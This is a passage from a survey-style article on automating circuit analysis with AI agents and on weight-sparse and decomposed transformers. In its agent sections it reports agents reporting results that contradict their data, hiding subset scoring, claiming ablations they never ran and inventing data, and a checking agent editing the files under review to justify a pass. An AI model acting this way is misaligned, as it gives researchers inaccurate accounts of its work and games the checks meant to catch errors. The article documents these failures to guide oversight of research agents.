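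Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but by only 3 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 point with Qwen. This is stronger evidence for letting an agent experiment than the comparison by Haklay and colleagues, perhaps because the models here could not recall the answers and the marking was stricter. But the gains depended on how well the model could plan and run a test.

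Without instructions to follow this loop, an agent may skip the tests. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also running on Sonnet 4.6. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12, it relied on observations alone, and in 4, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet its task descriptions were correct as often as HYVE's, about 77% of the time, though HYVE did better on role tags and role descriptions. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has studied the circuit's mechanism.

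### An arithmetic circuit in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on part of Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. They used a circuit for adding three numbers, which Mamidanna and colleagues had located in 2025, after the tested models' reported training cutoff. The published work did not give a role for each component, so Khan's team ran experiments on ten of them to establish reference answers. They deliberately included some components that seem to favour the right answer but have little effect when removed. Three people then rated HYVE's descriptions.

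| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best task descriptions on the small models but did worst here. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer just because the component's output correlated with the answer. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only ten components, but the gap between Gemini and Claude is large enough to take seriously.

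The loop of hypothesis and test worked best in Claude's analysis of head 16.1. Claude first hypothesised that this head is a main route for the third number. Removing the head did not lower accuracy, so Claude rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head is a backup. It then removed the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell much more. The IOI team had found the backup name movers in much the same way.

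### Agents that run the whole study

HYVE and the agent built by Haklay and colleagues both started from a finished circuit. Other agents have tried to find the circuit as well. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had agents replicate ten published interpretability studies and investigate ten open questions, such as which circuits are related to sarcasm. To check the results, they built MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code. It reads the report, reruns the code and uses a checklist to assess whether the evidence supports the claims, whether a new run gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for other models or prompts.

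Some of the agents' conclusions contradicted their own data. In a replication of the IOI study, the agent reported strong support for its circuit, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a higher score. Removing another agent's circuit, which was supposed to handle unanswerable questions, did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts of the model, which undermines the claim that the circuit is important. A third agent scored its circuit for acronyms on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about MechEvalAgent, also describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not.

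Bai and colleagues also checked ten collections of code that people had written for published research, bringing the total to 30 outputs. More than 90% of the 30 failed at least one reproducibility check. The human code had errors too. One project, for example, reported results from attacks on a model but did not include the code for them.

Human experts using the same checklist as MechEvalAgent found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because it checked each output three times and counted a problem if any run found one, while one expert checked each output once. Some of the 51 come from different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. Still, the program found real errors that take people a long time to find. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output,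 while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the agents' work and about an hour for the human projects.

The experts found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one agent had presented a neuron's effect on translation as its average effect across several tasks. MechEvalAgent also needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to them.

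### What this means for researchers

*You and Your Research Agent* (Bissell, Byun and Balsam, 2025), an account of Goodfire's own use of agents, describes similar behavior. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might invent data to complete the figure. Agents also presented weak results as meaningful and accepted a perfect score that came from an error in the code. Bissell and colleagues point out that a programmer's agent can run tests to check whether its code works, but no such test can establish that a research conclusion is right.

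Goodfire found some ways to reduce the problem. A second agent can criticise the first, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Several agents can also work on the same question independently, which produces either different ideas or a replication. In an early test, Goodfire's agent rediscovered a feature that researchers had reported in a genomics model.

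More recent systems cover more of the research process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that find and explain features, but not circuits. *Mechanist* (2026) presents a group of agents that starts from a topic in the user's own words, forms hypotheses, runs experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and checks the evidence. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that interpretability agents gained no clear benefit from extra tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

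The two main studies of circuit explanation used models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, which limited GPT-5.4 the most, but better code would not fix a test that cannot distinguish between two explanations or a conclusion that contradicts the data. Khan and colleagues therefore see agents as assistants that propose roles and design tests. They want failed or incomplete experiments to remain visible so that a person can review them. This shifts the researcher's work from running experiments to checking them. Goodfire already reports that human checking is the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

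## Do readable circuits form by themselves in models trained to be sparse?

Search programs, labelling programs and agents all have to work with the structure that training leaves in a model. Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. If most connections were missing from the start, there would be fewer to search through and explain.

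In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights set to zero. This limits how many connections each neuron has, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits only how many features are active at once.

### Training with mostly zeros

The OpenAI models are small GPT-2-style transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, a program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The model starts dense, and the program gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also allows only a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

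A neuron in such a model can read from only a few channels of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the residual stream vector. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels. The graph is also very fine-grained. Its nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of single residual channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights.

Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions of text. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions.

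### Twenty hand-written tasks

Researchers still need a task to find a circuit. The OpenAI team wrote 20 by hand, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. In others, it must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, or whether to open a file for reading or writing.

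For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It does this by training a mask over the nodes, much like the mask-learning methods for ordinary models. The program replaces each removed node's value with its average over the training text, so it doesn't need counterfactual prompts.

At the same task loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts text about equally well. They were sufficient for the tasks, since they reached the target loss with everything else ablated, and necessary, since ablating only the circuit made performance much worse.

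### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token in the prompt attends to the opening mark.
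3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies a positive number to the last token after a double mark and a negative number after a single one.
4. This number raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The team interpreted three circuits this way, choosing them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and checking descriptions with patching experiments.

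Gao and colleagues hope people will eventually be able to trace such circuits without starting from a task, by following edges from one understood node to the next. To estimate how hard this would be, they counted all the edges connecting the main parts of each circuit to the rest of the model.

| Circuit | Edges to the rest of the model | Could someone trace it without a task? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The team is optimistic |
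| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Probably very difficult |

Even in these models, then, only the simplest circuit comes close to being readable without a task.

One head in the bracket circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. From this, the team predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than a low task loss.

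### Small circuits can still be wrong

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to solve a simplified version of IOI, and to choose between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on the pronoun and IOI tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

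Drori then tested whether the circuits reflect what the full model does. In a nonsense version of the pronoun task, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for this, but pruning still found one with over 95% accuracy. It had about 30 nodes, while the real task needed about 10.

Pruning also changed how some parts worked. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model, but attends to all tokens equally in the pruned circuit. It still succeeds there only because its remaining value channels respond almost exclusively to names. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would miss how the full model picks out the name.

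The simplified IOI task uses sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the pruning prompts, the two people always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The resulting circuits generalised in very different ways. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0, while the full model averaged 0.81.

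These results may overstate the problem for OpenAI's circuits, because Drori replaced removed activations with zeros instead of averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought averages might have given more faithful ones. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. OpenAI's necessity test doesn't rule the problem out, because the full model may depend on a node that plays a different role in the pruned circuit.

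### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the hardware for this does about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the rest of the chip, but programs can't use it well when the numbers contain scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

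To study an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with "bridges". A bridge before each attention and MLP layer converts between the two models' activations. During training, the team also ran inputs through the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and rewarded outputs that matched the dense model's.

The team tested the bridges on two tasks, using a dense model and a sparse model with four layers each. In the first, they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from "double" to "single" and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less.

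Both results suggest that the two models represent the same information in ways that a bridge can translate. They don't establish that the dense model uses the same steps as the sparse circuit. The team calls the work preliminary, and a person chose which channel to change in each case.

### Explaining one weight at a time

The OpenAI circuits explain what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a description of when a weight matters that holds for all text, without choosing a task first. Their pipeline works on one nonzero MLP weight at a time:

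1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
2. Collect the passages that account for 90% of the total change.
3. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write 100 short Python functions that each try to describe where the weight matters.
4. Test each function and keep the best one.

The test consists of two checks. "Recovery" measures how much of the damage disappears when the weight is restored only where the function applies:

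recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

"Inverse" is the same calculation with the weight restored only on tokens where the function does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.0009, inverse is 0.1. With these scores, the function describes the weight well. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the function applies to no more than half of all tokens.

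One weight in the OpenAI model, for example, matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model that responds to numbers has nine input weights with different functions, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

The table gives the share of sampled weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose functions passed reliably across ten more text samples.

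| Model | Same text used to write the function | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold between them. Part of the gap is because single weights in dense models have such small effects that noise can hide them. The order of the four models stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but the shares differed by up to about 30 percentage points.

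Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the functions could not express, since most of the functions only check for particular tokens. Even a successful function describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Splitting the weights of ordinary models

Parameter decomposition tries to get similar parts from a dense model that is already trained, by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 10,000 pieces were in use, but on average only 205 mattered at any one token. Some pieces in attention layers span several heads, so they can describe computations that a graph of separate heads would divide.

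The decomposition is approximate. Using only the pieces that mattered at each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing the pieces marked as unimportant can also change the output. When an adversarial program had 20 steps to find the most damaging way to remove them, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.8, and with 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable.

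Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, borrow a technique for compressing models. They replace a matrix W with the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in A and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in B. A person sets the total number of nonzero entries, and a program alternately adjusts A and B to reproduce the original matrix's output on sample text. Another version uses no text and fits A and B to the weights alone. An ordinary circuit search can then rank and ablate the units.

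On one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, this method needed a few thousand tokens of text to reach a low error, while a transcoder needed about a million. The method's circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, documentation strings and gendered pronouns also had far fewer edges than the transcoder's. Counting edges favours sparse units almost by definition, because a transcoder feature can connect to every channel, but Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also needed fewer units.

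They also replaced every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small at once. The errors added up, so they had to adjust the nonzero values with further training. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and needed less than 1% as many training tokens, not counting the text originally used to train GPT-2. Both models kept about a third of their weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison doesn't show that decomposition gives equally readable circuits.

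Fewer connections don't guarantee a clear meaning. Of six highly ranked units in a Greater-Than circuit, four seemed to concern numbers or quantities, and two concerned syntax or names. Yan and colleagues also warn that the units are not unique and can change with the sample text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) add another constraint by tying every piece of a matrix to a feature in the model's activations. They tested the pieces by giving a language model five passages and asking it to pick the one that belonged to a different piece, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table compares their method with Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one matrix in each model.

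| Model | Pieces tied to features | Method from Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

The older method did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better than chance on Qwen. A rival team ran it and may not have found its best settings, but Yan and colleagues also had trouble getting the method to reproduce a single matrix accurately.

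Cao and colleagues then decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and looked for the IOI circuit. In one S-inhibition head, removing a single pair of pieces from the weights greatly weakened the attention pattern that the manual study had described. This locates the mechanism more precisely than identifying the whole head would. But the team already knew which heads to examine and what to look for. Some pieces were also too broad, such as one that responded to any token after a name instead of only the token after "John".

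### Which decisions move into training

Sparse training removes some of the choices in a circuit study, but it makes others earlier.

| Decision | In a model trained to be sparse |
|---|---|
| Size and training of a feature dictionary | Disappears, because the model's own neurons and channels are the nodes |
| Counterfactual prompts for ablation | Disappear, because averages over the training text replace removed nodes |
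| How few connections a part should have | Moves into training, as the share of nonzero weights |
| How many parts can be active at once | Moves into training, as the share of active nodes |
| Which tasks to study | Stays with the researcher |
| The ablation and the target loss | Stay with the researcher |
| What each part does, and whether the explanation is good enough | Stays with the researcher |

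The choice of training text also matters more. The OpenAI team generated some of its Python training data to be especially simple and repetitive, hoping interesting circuits would appear in smaller models. The team also gave the model a separate table of which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights would not have to store this information.

Choices made in training take a lot of compute to revisit. To try a different sparsity level, researchers have to train another model rather than just rerun a search, as they can with an ACDC threshold. Repeating a decomposition of an existing model takes less compute, but researchers still choose how sparse the pieces should be.

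The method from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim comes closest to removing the need to choose a task, since it starts from a weight and examines ordinary text. But it explains each weight separately and doesn't join them into a circuit.

### Larger models and harder tasks

The evidence for readable circuits comes from small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues could not yet scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the circuits harder to interpret. Each of their tasks has two possible answers, and in the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

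Decomposition has been applied to larger models, but only to one matrix at a time. In their largest test, Yan and colleagues decomposed one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. The test showed that a small set of units in that matrix can affect simple tasks, but it did not show how the whole model carries them out. The only whole model that either they or Cao and colleagues decomposed was GPT-2 Small.

Gao and colleagues suggest two next steps. One is to train a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3 (2020) and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. The other is to build a bridged sparse model for one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. A person would again have to choose the behaviour and the text that represents it. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated tools to read them, and accept that some behaviour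 may have no simple description.
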